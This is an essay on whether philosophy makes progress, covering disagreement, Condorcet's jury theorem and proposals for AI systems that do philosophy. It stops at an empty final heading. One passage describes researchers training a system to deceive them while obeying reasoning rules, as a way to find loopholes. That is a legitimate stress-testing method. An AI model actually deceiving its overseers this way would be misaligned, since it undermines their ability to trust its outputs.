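Stoljar's example is the idea that a conscious state consists in being aware of properties, not merely in having them. On this view, seeing a ripe tomato involves being aware of redness. He says that many otherwise opposed theories share this idea and that even its critics usually object only that it doesn't cover every conscious state. In *Williamson on Laws and Progress in Philosophy* (2019), he adds that an answer need not take any particular form. People who insist on a definition of consciousness in other terms will probably be disappointed, but information about the role conscious states play in thought and action is also an answer.

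This account of what an answer can be is sensible, but it makes progress harder to verify. Information is good only if it is correct, and wide acceptance of the idea about awareness doesn't show that it is correct.

### Slezak's objection from history

In his reply to Stoljar, also called *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, Peter Slezak argues that Stoljar defines problems too narrowly. He compares this to noticing people's noses and freckles but missing what people have in common. Descartes wanted to know how to reconcile the mental with the physical facts, and Slezak thinks philosophers still face that puzzle, although their view of the physical facts has changed. The Roman poet Lucretius conceived of atoms differently than we do, but a world made of atoms raised the same difficulty about the mind.

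Slezak supports this with cases. In 1674 Nicolas Malebranche wrote that a man who had never eaten a melon, or seen red or blue, could not learn what these are like by consulting an idea of his own soul. Malebranche concluded that heat, pain and colour cannot be features of extension, which can have only shapes and motions. This looks very much like Jackson's knowledge argument. Jackson later came to reject the argument, and Slezak finds essentially his criticism in Antoine Arnauld's seventeenth-century attack on Malebranche.

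Another case is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980 to show that a computer could manipulate symbols without understanding them. Joseph Glanvill had asked in 1661 how the soul could interpret motions in the nerves, and compared the soul to an illiterate person who sees letters without knowing what they mean. Slezak also discusses the recent dispute over whether mental images are like pictures. Critics of the picture theory say it confuses the properties of a thing with those of its representation. Descartes had already warned against explaining perception by little pictures in the head, and Arnauld accused Malebranche of the same confusion.

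Similar passages are fairly weak evidence that nothing has changed. A historian who looks for anticipations of a modern argument will usually find some, and Glanvill had no theory of computation to argue about. But Malebranche's argument seriously weakens Stoljar's position. It works in much the same way if "extension" is replaced with "whatever physics describes". This suggests that the difficulty never came mainly from identifying matter with extension, a view philosophers gave up.

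Stoljar can still defend his own thesis against the objection. He claims that philosophers have solved reasonably many problems, which could be true even if they have failed to solve the ones Slezak describes. Slezak concedes Stoljar's positive arguments "in certain narrowly specified respects" and says he is concerned with what they leave out. Stoljar can also point out that an answer to Descartes's argument does not answer Jackson's, so the two arguments pose different problems in a clear sense.

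Stoljar has more trouble showing that the solved problems are the ones people cared about. Many readers of Descartes wanted to know how anything physical could produce experience, and Slezak is right that this puzzle has survived. Stoljar also relies on only two examples. He calls them central and representative, but one is doubtful, and two examples he chose himself don't establish that philosophers have solved reasonably many problems. Slezak chose his cases too, so neither philosopher shows what proportion of old problems have been solved.

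### How much philosophers agree on

Optimists can also point to the many things that philosophers don't dispute. Frances, in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, sorts these into three groups. Reasons claims concern the strengths and weaknesses of a position. For example, experts agree that anyone who thinks the mind is a separate substance has trouble explaining how it interacts with the body. Basic claims, such as that a reasonable belief can be false or that a true belief can fall short of knowledge, are so familiar that philosophers hardly notice them. Conditional claims concern what follows if some disputed view is true or false. Frances guesses that over 90 per cent of the relevant experts would accept each of the basic claims about knowledge and belief that he lists. He also guesses that a couple of dozen philosophers could together produce thousands of Reasons claims.

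These are guesses, but the first two groups are plausible, and the claims in them are less trivial than they sound. Students may need months of reading to understand some of the Reasons claims. The Conditional claims are less convincing. One of Frances's examples is that if consequentialism is false, then virtue ethics is true. A philosopher who has ruled out deontology will accept this, but deontologists, who were the largest group in the 2009 survey, will not. Frances says an author has to put a good deal into the "if" part to win wide agreement. But adding more conditions makes the claim less informative.

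Frances thinks the 2009 survey found so much disagreement only because of the questions it asked, and that physicists could easily list thirty questions that divide them just as much. But he concedes that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the questions that occupied philosophers in 1915, and that philosophers in 1915 rarely knew the answers to the questions of 1815. He says that nothing like this is true of astronomy, physics, chemistry or biology. This is very close to what Chalmers claims.

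Herman Cappelen, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Philosophical Methodology* (2017), disputes the comparison itself. He says there is no evidence that philosophers disagree more than people in comparable fields, and he thinks economics and psychology are closer to philosophy than physics is. He conjectures that economists are at least as divided over their central questions but worry less about it because they have higher social standing. He also suspects that some of the disagreement in the survey is merely verbal. Two people who give different answers about physicalism don't disagree if they mean different things by the word, and Chalmers himself has written that verbal disputes are common in philosophy.

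Cappelen adds that when philosophers begin to agree about a group of questions, those questions often become a separate discipline, as happened with economics, psychology and linguistics. If so, a survey of present-day philosophers will miss some of philosophy's successes. This is a fair objection to how people measure philosophy's progress, but it doesn't show that philosophers have solved the problems of free will or the existence of God, which have stayed in philosophy.

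Cappelen accepts that some philosophical disagreement is genuine and will last, because philosophers who disagree about a question often disagree about what counts as evidence on it. But he thinks a field can know something without agreeing on it. Suppose 10,000 people are looking for a golden coin. One finds it, seven others find fakes they think are real, and the group splits evenly over which coin is real. Cappelen thinks its members can still say "we have found the coin". Perhaps they can, but someone who asks the group for the real coin still won't know which of the eight to take.

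Cappelen also asks why anyone should value big questions more than small ones, about which philosophers have learned a lot. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) gives the good reason that many small questions are interesting mostly because they might contribute to a larger debate. For example, working out exactly how an argument against free will fails is useful mainly because people want to know about free will.

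### Philosophy as one science among others

Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophers underrate their progress because they have an outdated picture of science. In *Armchair Philosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as a science, though not a natural science. Mathematics, the most rigorous science, doesn't rely on experiments either. Its proofs start from principles that mathematicians accept without proof. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that people believe these principles largely because they can see that the consequences are true. Williamson thinks philosophers can defend a theory in a similar way, by showing that a few simple principles explain many separate facts.

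Biologists have few universal laws, and they often make progress by building better models, which are precise descriptions of simplified cases. For example, a biologist can study why species don't have three sexes by modeling three-sex reproduction and seeing what goes wrong. Philosophers have found few universal laws outside logic, but they build models too. They have mathematical models of what people know about one another's knowledge, which computer scientists and economists now use, and formal accounts of how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words. Williamson says that today's models of knowledge and meaning are far better than those of 1950.

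This is some of the best evidence that philosophers make progress, partly because people in other fields rely on the results. It is weaker evidence of progress on the big questions. A better model of what one person knows about another's knowledge doesn't settle the sceptic's question of whether anyone knows that there is an external world.

Stoljar shares Williamson's general position, anti-exceptionalism, which Stoljar defines in the review as the view that philosophy has the same kinds of goals and methods as other disciplines, along with a reasonable expectation of success. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold a version on which the ultimate goal is understanding, whereas Stoljar would say it is knowledge. To defend the claim that philosophy makes progress, they distinguish fundamental questions from the ones philosophers are working on now. Stoljar replies that this doesn't answer critics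 such as Philip Kitcher, who complain that the current questions are too small for answering them to be much of an achievement. Optimists also have to show that philosophers have solved problems that matter.

### Whether this contradicts Chalmers

Stoljar's argument that many philosophical problems have been solved gives little reason to reject Chalmers's claim, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, that philosophy has made less progress than the sciences. Stoljar is mainly arguing against people who think philosophy has made no progress, or none on important problems, and Chalmers also rejects the view that it has made none at all. Stoljar doesn't compare the number of problems solved in philosophy with the number solved in the sciences.

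Chalmers and defenders of this reply may disagree about what the old questions were. The result of Chalmers's test depends on how an investigator words the questions from the start of the period. Suppose someone had asked philosophers in 1650 whether the mind is physical. Their successors would still be divided. Had the question been whether matter is nothing but extension, their successors would have converged almost completely on "no". Both questions mattered to Descartes, and Chalmers's method doesn't specify which to use.

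If investigators used the narrower wording throughout, philosophy would score better than Chalmers says. The sciences might score better too, because scientists have settled many narrowly worded questions. Until someone draws up matching lists of old problems from philosophy and the sciences in their original wording, Chalmers's comparative claim remains the more likely one. Even so, Stoljar's examples show that we can't safely infer from a topic's long history that nobody has ever settled anything about it.

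## The reply that progress does not require agreement

Stoljar accepts that philosophers make progress by answering questions, and argues that they have answered some. Other philosophers doubt that agreement on answers is the right thing to look for. Some think the goal of philosophy is understanding, which can grow while people still disagree. Others suspect that something would be wrong with a community of philosophers who all agreed, or that their agreement would reveal little about who is right.

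How much disagreement matters depends on what progress is. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton borrow four accounts of progress from philosophers of science. On these accounts, a field progresses when its theories get closer to the truth, when it solves problems, when it gains knowledge, or when it gains understanding. Disagreement most directly threatens progress in knowledge, because knowing something usually requires a good reason to believe it, and the dissent of many able colleagues may undermine that reason. But a theory can be closer to the truth than its predecessor even if nobody has good reason to believe it.

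### Understanding as the goal

In *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, Dellsén, Firing and colleagues develop the account based on understanding. On their definition, people understand a thing to the extent that they accurately and comprehensively represent what it depends on, what it doesn't depend on, and what depends on it. A field makes progress on a topic to the extent that its research puts people in a position to understand that topic better.

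Dellsén and colleagues use knowledge as an example. According to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, whether a person knows something depends only on whether it is true, whether she believes it and whether she has good reason to believe it. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this theory in 1963. In a standard case of the same kind, someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is true and she has good reason for it, but she doesn't seem to know what time it is. Knowledge must therefore depend on something more. Gettier didn't say what, and Dellsén and colleagues agree that a correct positive theory would have been greater progress. But Gettier's readers could correct one mistake in their understanding of what knowledge depends on.

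Other philosophical work only helps people make progress later. Suppose two people drive home drunk, and one hits a pedestrian while the other meets nobody. Most people blame the first driver more, although the two were equally reckless. Philosophers call this moral luck. The concept started a debate that might eventually settle what blame depends on.

Gettier's article also shows that understanding can increase along with disagreement. Philosophers responded with many rival theories of what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief, and they haven't settled on one. They probably disagree more about what knowledge is than they did before the article, but they know more about what a theory of it has to explain.

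Free will is a better test because it is one of the big questions. Keren argues in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy* that philosophers have come to understand this problem much better over the past sixty years, largely by recognising the importance of questions that hardly anyone thought important before 1960. One such question is whether people could change their ordinary beliefs, attitudes and practices about responsibility and desert. Compatibilists and their opponents can both see why this question matters without giving up their positions.

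Dellsén and colleagues argue that progress depends on what research makes available to people, not on what experts currently believe, so it doesn't require anyone's understanding to actually improve. They use a story by the philosopher Alexander Bird in which a scientist publishes a discovery in a journal, and everyone who read the article dies or forgets it. Years later, a researcher in a related field finds the discovery and uses it. It would be odd to say that science had regressed in the meantime. On their account, a field can progress without consensus, and even if nobody is justified in believing its best theory.

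But the definition still requires accuracy, so disagreement remains a problem. Dellsén and colleagues concede that when experts divide fairly evenly between incompatible views, and outsiders have no realistic way to tell who is right, the outsiders are poorly placed to improve their understanding, even if one group of experts is entirely correct. They say this may be true of many central philosophical issues, though not of countless others. The surveys suggest it is true of several big questions, including what makes acts right. Their account therefore gives a good reason to count Gettier's article as progress, but much less reason to think philosophy has done well on the questions that concern Chalmers.

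Keren thinks that philosophers aim to understand philosophical problems, including where a problem comes from, what solutions people have proposed, and the reasons for and against each. Philosophers can clearly make this kind of progress while disagreeing about the solution. Dellsén and colleagues object that studying only problems and theories teaches philosophers nothing about the parts of the world that people didn't invent. They want philosophers to find out, for example, what free will itself depends on.

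Keren defends this view of the goal with a thought experiment. Suppose that whenever a certain kind of activity occurs in a person's amygdala, the philosophical proposition she is thinking about is true. A brain scan could then show that there are moral facts without giving anyone any idea why. Keren imagines one society of philosophers that relies entirely on such evidence and another that uses ordinary arguments, which improve its members' understanding but probably won't lead them to the answers. Keren would rather join the second society, and so would most of the philosophers who have responded to the example.

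Their choice shows that these philosophers want more than answers, but it doesn't show that they care little about answers. Someone who wanted to know whether there is a god would surely ask to see the scan before going back to the arguments. Keren also points out that mathematicians often find new proofs of old theorems to see why the theorems are true. This is good evidence that mathematicians value understanding, but they also value the first proof.

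In passages that Keren quotes, Chalmers agrees that philosophers have a "greatly increased understanding" of the issues behind the big questions. But he considers such understanding a secondary goal, and says that taking comfort in it involves "a lowering of our sights for philosophy". Keren could answer that understanding is in one way the higher goal, since people can know that something is true without understanding why. But fully understanding the problem of free will probably requires knowing whether people have free will, and philosophers are far from knowing that.

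Keren replies that progress requires only improvement. Copernicus wrongly thought that the earth moves around the sun in a circle, but astronomers who accepted this understood the heavens better than those who put the earth at the centre. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks philosophers can't progress while they disagree. It doesn't show that philosophers have progressed as much as scientists, who have both improved their understanding and answered many of their big questions.

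### Whether agreement could be a defect

Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, argues that lasting agreement may even be a bad sign. She imagines two communities, each with thousands of philosophers and a history of centuries or more. In the convergent community, nearly everyone gives the same answers to the most basic questions. For instance, nearly all of them might think that morality is entirely a matter of maximising pleasure, and argue only about which version of this theory is best. In the divergent community, philosophers defend almost every possible answer, and whenever most of them seem to have settled on one, a new generation overturns it.

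Helton finds it obvious that the convergent community falls short of some philosophical ideal, though she doesn't claim to know exactly why. For all anyone can tell, the divergent community might be ideal.

Helton argues that unfamiliarity doesn't explain why the convergent community seems wrong. Leonardo da Vinci longed for flying machines, which were far more unfamiliar, and many philosophers find the present disagreement embarrassing, so they can hardly be attached to it. An assumption that someone is suppressing dissent doesn't explain the reaction either, because Helton has it when she imagines that everyone is free to think as they like, and even when she imagines that compelling arguments brought them to agree. She also cites Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who point out that people with different starting points can follow the rules of probability perfectly when they revise their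 beliefs and still never agree.

If the reaction is mistaken, Helton thinks, something must explain why it is so hard to imagine how an ideal community could agree. Leonardo, by contrast, could at least sketch a flying machine. The best explanation she can find is that philosophy's present methods could never produce well-founded agreement, however skilfully philosophers used them. On this view, which Helton calls philosophical primitivism, philosophers have entirely the wrong tools, like people before the rise of science. She finds it so unappealing that she tentatively accepts the alternative, that in at least some areas of philosophy, a large and long-lived community that agrees on the core questions is defective.

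This last step is weak, because an unappealing view can be true. McGinn and van Inwagen already suspect that humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions, which is about as discouraging. Readers may also be reacting to the convergent community's apparent dogmatism rather than to its agreement. As Helton first describes it, the community seems to have agreed throughout its history, so it doesn't show convergence in Chalmers's sense of an increase in agreement. A community that argued for a thousand years, explored every serious alternative and only then came to agree would seem much less dogmatic. Helton would still find it defective, but she offers little argument to a reader who doesn't. She also mentions, without pursuing it, the milder view that agreement is a sign of neither success nor defect.

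### What agreement would be worth

Agreement among philosophers could be harmless and still be poor evidence. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, asks when agreement is a sign of truth, and starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that the members of a group vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

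- Independence: no member's vote depends on how another member votes.
- Competence: each member has a better than even chance of being right.

If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows, approaching certainty. Later versions of the theorem require only that the members' average chance of being right is above one half.

For a group with an odd number of members, *n*, who each have the same chance *p* of being right, the calculation is:

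P(majority is right) = the sum, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* members are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. With 101 voters, a majority is at least 51. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the average number who are right is about 55.5, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong only when the number falls about one standard deviation or more below that average, so it is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each voter is right 45 per cent of the time, that figure drops to about 16 per cent.

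| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A large majority can therefore be strong evidence for an answer or equally strong evidence against it, depending on whether the voters are right slightly more or slightly less than half the time. If they are right exactly half the time, the majority is no better than a coin toss, however many people vote.

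Smith thinks that philosophers may be independent enough. They influence one another, but they seldom adopt a view just because someone else holds it. She also cites David Estlund, who showed that the theorem can still hold when people follow opinion leaders to some extent, which has the same effect as making the group smaller. But Smith may overestimate philosophers' independence. She herself mentions G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his contemporaries who studied at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is, while most who studied at Harvard didn't. If shared training made 101 philosophers equivalent to 11 independent ones, the 84 per cent in the table would fall to 63. A similar worry applies to agreement among AI models that learned from much the same text.

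Smith's main argument is about competence. Myside bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to seek, produce and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Smith relies partly on a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. As she reports it, they showed people two invented studies of capital punishment, one with evidence that it deters murder and one with evidence that it doesn't. Supporters found the first study significantly more convincing, and opponents found the second more convincing. The researchers concluded that the same evidence can strengthen the views of both sides.

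Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from myside bias. Smith cites several studies in which more intelligent people were just as prone to it, and some evidence that they are better at justifying what they already think. Nearly all the participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. This would tend to weaken any correlation between intelligence and bias, but some of the correlations were zero.

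If philosophers reason this way, they will usually keep the answer they start with, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that nine in ten keep their first view. If 60 per cent start out right, 58 per cent will end up right (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). If 40 per cent start out right, 42 per cent will end up right. Nobody can tell which case holds without already knowing the answer. Smith concludes that for any given philosophical question, we lack good reason to think that philosophers meet the competence condition. Their agreement therefore doesn't give us even a provisional reason to believe what they agree on.

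Smith allows that some questions may be exceptions. Few people have strong feelings about the rules of modal logic before they study it, while many do about God or the role of government. But students can become attached to a theory early in their training, as Cohen's example suggests, so she doubts that anyone can say which questions are exceptions.

The competence condition can still hold despite myside bias. Suppose that one in ten philosophers who start out right change their minds, as do three in ten who start out wrong. Most philosophers in both groups keep their first view, but a field that starts evenly split ends up 60 per cent right (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). Smith could answer that nobody has shown that philosophical arguments favour the truth in this way, but she hasn't shown that they don't. Someone who thinks they probably do should treat agreement as at least weak evidence that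 the agreed view is true.

Her argument is also less effective against growing agreement. If many philosophers gave up their convictions and mostly moved in the same direction, myside bias would not explain it. Smith discusses some who changed their minds, such as Frank Jackson, who rejected his own knowledge argument. She replies that a bias is only a tendency, and that myside bias helps explain why such conversions are rare. A field can also come to agree without conversions, if new members arrive with different convictions. The growth of atheism among philosophers may owe as much to changes in the wider society as to arguments about God.

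### Whether science escapes the problem

If this reasoning worked against every field, it would suggest that scientific consensus is worthless too. Smith thinks scientists are just as prone to myside bias as philosophers, but that their work limits the damage because they disagree less about what counts as evidence and can settle more questions by collecting data. In the eighteenth century, the leading theory of combustion held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Many of its supporters adjusted the theory to fit the experiments of Antoine Lavoisier and others, but eventually there was too much to explain away, and chemists had abandoned it by the early 1800s.

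The capital-punishment experiment is an awkward case for this defence. Whether executions deter murder is an empirical question, and the participants were judging what looked like empirical studies, but they were still biased. Unlike these participants, chemists could repeat and refine their experiments until the phlogiston theory became too hard to defend. The chemists may also have cared less about the answer to begin with, and by Smith's own account, myside bias is strongest when people already have convictions.

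Keren objects that scientists also rely on philosophical assumptions, such as the existence of an external world. If agreement on these were worthless, agreement on scientific results might be too. But Smith suggests that the external world may be one of the exceptions, because most philosophers probably believe in it from the start and may well be right. Besides, both sides in the dispute over phlogiston believed in an external world, so the assumption couldn't have favoured either of them.

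Smith's claim therefore seems right about chemistry. It is less convincing about fields where people can't easily run decisive experiments, and she accepts that disputes about data analysis in the social sciences are more open to bias. Mathematicians avoid much of the problem without doing experiments, because they can check proofs. Verifiable questions seem to be what protects a field, and how verifiable the questions are varies within the sciences and within philosophy.

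Smith considers her conclusion good news, because it frees philosophers from a standard they were never going to meet. They can still clarify concepts, connect different subjects and identify the possible answers. But this is an odd comfort if philosophers may be no more reliable than a coin toss on the big questions. Unreliability is a worse problem than disagreement, and agreeing would not fix it.

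### What disagreement does to a philosopher's knowledge

Disagreement may also make it unreasonable for a philosopher to believe her own views. Coliva and Doulas set out the argument, which they adapt from Zach Barnett:

1. Someone who has good reason to think that an opponent is her epistemic peer should withhold belief about the matter they disagree on.
2. Many disagreements in philosophy are like this.
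3. Therefore philosophers are not rational in believing many of the views they defend.

Epistemic peers are people who are equally intelligent, well informed, competent and unbiased. If knowledge requires rational belief, it also follows that philosophers don't know these views to be true, even if they are.

A standard example supports the first premise. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets £43 while the other gets £45. Neither should be confident until they have checked, even though one of them may have made no mistake. Philosophers call this a conciliatory response to disagreement. Defenders of the steadfast response say that a person who reasoned correctly may keep her belief, because her opponent made the mistake. Coliva and Doulas doubt that this helps much in philosophy. A philosopher can seldom show that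 an opponent reasoned badly, except by pointing to premises that the opponent finds less plausible.

Coliva and Doulas support the second premise by citing Hilary Kornblith, who would find it reassuring to be smarter or better informed than the philosophers who disagree with him but concludes that he isn't. Critics can answer that real peers are rare because the definition of a peer is so strict, as Dellsén and colleagues note in *Thinking about Progress*.

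The restaurant example is persuasive partly because the friends could have checked each other's sums many times before. Philosophers can't compare their records on the big questions because nobody has a list of correct answers. This makes it harder to establish that an opponent is a peer, but it doesn't give a philosopher any reason to think she is more reliable than her opponents. A better objection is that the first premise applies to itself. Able philosophers disagree about whether to be conciliatory, so anyone who accepts the premise should apparently withhold belief in it. The premise could still be true, but this problem makes it a shaky basis for doubting most of philosophy.

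If the argument succeeds, philosophers are irrational if they believe their own views and seem insincere if they don't. Coliva and Doulas describe some ways out. Sanford Goldberg suggests that philosophers can regard a view as more likely than not without fully believing it. Barnett recommends setting aside the fact that others disagree and asking which view the remaining evidence supports. Helen Beebee suggests adopting a view as a working commitment, to see whether it can form part of a stable and coherent position. Any of these would let philosophers go on arguing honestly, but adopting one means conceding that philosophers don't know many of the things they argue for.

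Coliva and Doulas try to defend more philosophical knowledge than this. They think that all inquiry depends on "hinges", which are assumptions that people accept but can't justify, such as the assumption that there is an external world. Philosophers who share the relevant hinges can settle some of their disagreements rationally and sometimes gain knowledge. If they disagree about a hinge, they can compare the practical advantages of accepting or rejecting it, but these don't show that it is true. This is a plausible account of our belief in an external world, but it offers less hope of settling disputes about God or free will if the opposing sides turn out to rely on different hinges.

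### Who knows, and whom to trust

Even if some philosophers know the answers to big questions, philosophers as a group may not. Scientists share knowledge largely by relying on results they haven't checked themselves. Many philosophers think relying on others in this way is inappropriate in philosophy, and that nobody should decide whether there is a god by asking an expert.

In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, Lewis Ross agrees that philosophers shouldn't take answers to big questions on trust, since a different colleague would probably give a different answer. But Ross thinks they can reasonably trust people in the same research programme, who share enough assumptions and methods to build on one another's work. For example, a philosopher who believes in maximising everyone's welfare can accept a like-minded colleague's analysis of a healthcare policy. Ross sees no reason why a group should have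 to re-examine its basic assumptions for every article, since individual philosophers don't have to.

This is a sensible defence of specialised work. But to an outsider, the colleague's result shows at most that a certain policy is best if welfare is what matters. Outsiders who reject that assumption have no reason to accept the conclusion, and the big questions are often about such assumptions.

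Ross also considers whether philosophers could know things as a community. Bird thinks a scientific community can know a result that all its current members have forgotten, as long as they would find it and rely on it when they needed it. Philosophers don't treat published work this way, and if they did, they would have to accept many contradictions. A research community within philosophy comes closer to having this kind of knowledge. Ross argues that such a community can know the answer to a big question, even though rival communities reject that answer, if its methods are reliable and it has found the truth. Its members may have been lucky to join it, but Ross, like Daly, doesn't think this kind of luck justifies scepticism.

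Even so, a philosophical community usually has no experiments that could convince its rivals, and Ross admits that any particular philosopher is rather unlikely to be in the right camp. Chalmers can accept nearly all of this because his thesis is about the field as a whole.

Dellsén, Lawler and Norton argue in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress (in Philosophy)?* that a field can make progress while its members disagree, and even while they come to disagree more. But people will then often be unable to tell progress from steps backwards. For example, one of the many theories of knowledge that philosophers proposed after Gettier may be correct. If so, the answer has been in print for years, but readers have no reliable way to pick it out.

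## What people expect of AI systems that do philosophy

If a correct theory of knowledge is already in print, an AI system that could pick it out would be very useful, provided people had good reason to trust its choice. Writers on the subject disagree about whether anyone could build such a system, and about whether every philosophical question has an answer that any careful thinker would have to accept.

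The least ambitious hope is that AI will give philosophers better tools. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, compare AI to the invention of writing. They describe software that would find relevant papers, turn arguments into formal logic and work out which positions support or undermine others. They argue that philosophers who used it would catch more of their own mistakes and so hold more true views. Noichl, in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, tried a tool of this kind in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 6,059 distinct positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and record whether each author was for or against them. Such a record could help people understand a debate. But a tool that finds objections to a theory can also find replies to them, and if Smith is right about myside bias, philosophers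 will mostly use it to defend the views they already hold.

### The hopeful case

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, gives odds of roughly 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, though he doesn't predict when. Even if the systems never get that far, he thinks they will probably come closer to the right answers than humans do.

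One reason people expect AI systems to make progress in philosophy is that they could work quickly. Philosophers rarely need experiments, so the systems wouldn't have to wait for laboratories. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this shows only that progress would be fast if the systems were good at philosophy.

The main reason to expect AI systems to be good at philosophy is an analogy with people. Humans know many things they can't verify, even though evolution selected them for reproducing and their philosophical ability was a by-product of general intelligence. Developers will aim more directly at clear thinking, so they should produce better philosophers than evolution did. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a world with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would have an enormous supply of intellectual labour for inventing ways to do philosophy well. But inventing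 them might already require the ability to find answers that nobody can check.

The analogy works best for beliefs that nearly everyone shares, and some of these depend on more evidence than they seem to. A commenter on the essay at Forethought pointed out that people believe in stars beyond the visible universe because a well-tested physical theory implies they exist. Bentham's Bulldog also claims that philosophers know the answers to harder questions, and that average utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, is false. People on opposite sides of many such questions feel equally sure, and at least one side is wrong. Developers who copy whatever gives humans philosophical knowledge may therefore also copy whatever makes them confident in their errors.

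Some philosophical knowledge may also depend on experience. A system that can't feel pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the system could learn this from human writing, or that people could build conscious systems to think about such questions.

In the essay's most cautious scenario, AI systems become very sharp philosophers, better than the best humans at stating claims precisely and thinking of objections. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates and somewhat below PhD students. The sharper future systems would probably still disagree as much as philosophers do today. Even an optimist therefore needs more than greater skill, and the essay describes two plans for making more progress.

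### A ladder of graders

The first plan relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Few readers could match the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, but many can tell that his work is very good. The plan has three steps:

1. Human philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and use them to grade AI systems.
2. Developers improve the systems until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
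3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The graders assess how well a system reasons, whatever it concludes, unless the conclusion is so bad that something must have gone wrong. Developers could also train several different systems this way and trust the answers that the systems converge on.

The reader who raised the evidence for distant stars also asked why anyone should think recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for a podcast at Forethought, doubts that AI systems can evaluate one another as well as the plan requires. Small errors could add up. If each generation had an independent 95 per cent chance of grading the next one properly, the chance that the first ten would all do so would be only about 60 per cent.

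Even perfect grading might not lead to agreement, because philosophers already recognise great skill in colleagues whose conclusions they reject. A utilitarian can give top marks to a follower of Kant, so grading might produce ever better utilitarians alongside ever better Kantians. Bentham's Bulldog sees this possibility but compares philosophy to biology, where anyone competent enough can see that evolution is true. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because biologists also had evidence from fossils and living species, which grading their reasoning would not have provided.

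### Testing rules of reasoning on known answers

The researcher Carl Shulman described the other plan in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising. Developers can already write rules for an AI system in ordinary language and use another model to check whether the system follows them. Shulman would do this with rules of good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before seeing the data, or asking whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side.

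Researchers would then measure how different sets of rules affect a system's accuracy on questions with known answers. They would keep the rules few and simple so that nobody could hide a list of preferred answers in them. To find loopholes, they would train a system to deceive them while obeying the rules. They could also set harder tests, such as whether a system given only the evidence available in 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics. If the rules passed, researchers would apply them to philosophy.

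In Bentham's Bulldog's version, developers build several superintelligent systems that reason differently. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. The developers rank the systems by how well they answer questions whose answers can be checked, then ask the best one, or a mixture of the best few, the questions that can't be checked.

Science offers some evidence that rules of reasoning matter. Shulman says only around half of the studies in prestigious journals may replicate. But when a journal commits to publishing a study based on its design, before anyone has seen the results, the findings replicate about as often as one would expect from their statistics. The plan could also help with moral disputes that depend on factual mistakes. Shulman's example is the argument that letting women into a profession would be bad because women didn't want to enter it. This is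 absurd, because if women didn't want to enter, there would be no need to keep them out.

The plan is much less convincing for disputes that would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose two systems forecast equally well, but one gives great weight to the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and the other gives it none. Hardly any forecast depends on whether that intuition is correct, so the ranking can't separate the systems, even though they will disagree about what makes acts right. Bentham's Bulldog admits that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and hopes that superintelligent systems would at least lack common human biases.

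A reader commenting at Forethought suggested also asking whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog proposed adding test questions whose answers people are confident about but cannot verify. Such questions would help exclude absurd systems but would not settle the disputed questions, because philosophers would have to agree on an answer before they could use it as a test.

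### If philosophy is an ordinary science

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post of April 2026, sets out a shorter argument for optimism, based on Williamson's view that philosophy is one science among others. If philosophers use much the same methods as scientists, AI systems that can use the methods of science should be able to do philosophy too. And if philosophy advances through many small contributions rather than rare strokes of genius, developers could speed it up by running many copies of a system on different parts of a problem. The post recommends considering this argument but says that Williamson is probably wrong.

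The argument can fail even if Williamson is right, because a field can be an ordinary science and still be hard to automate. He holds that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, but those sciences differ greatly in how easily people can check results. Developers can train a system on mathematics by rewarding correct proofs, but they can't do the same for economic history, even though it is an ordinary field of research.

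An AI system that applied philosophers' current methods faster might build better models of knowledge and meaning but leave the disagreements about God and free will unresolved.

### Wei Dai's doubts

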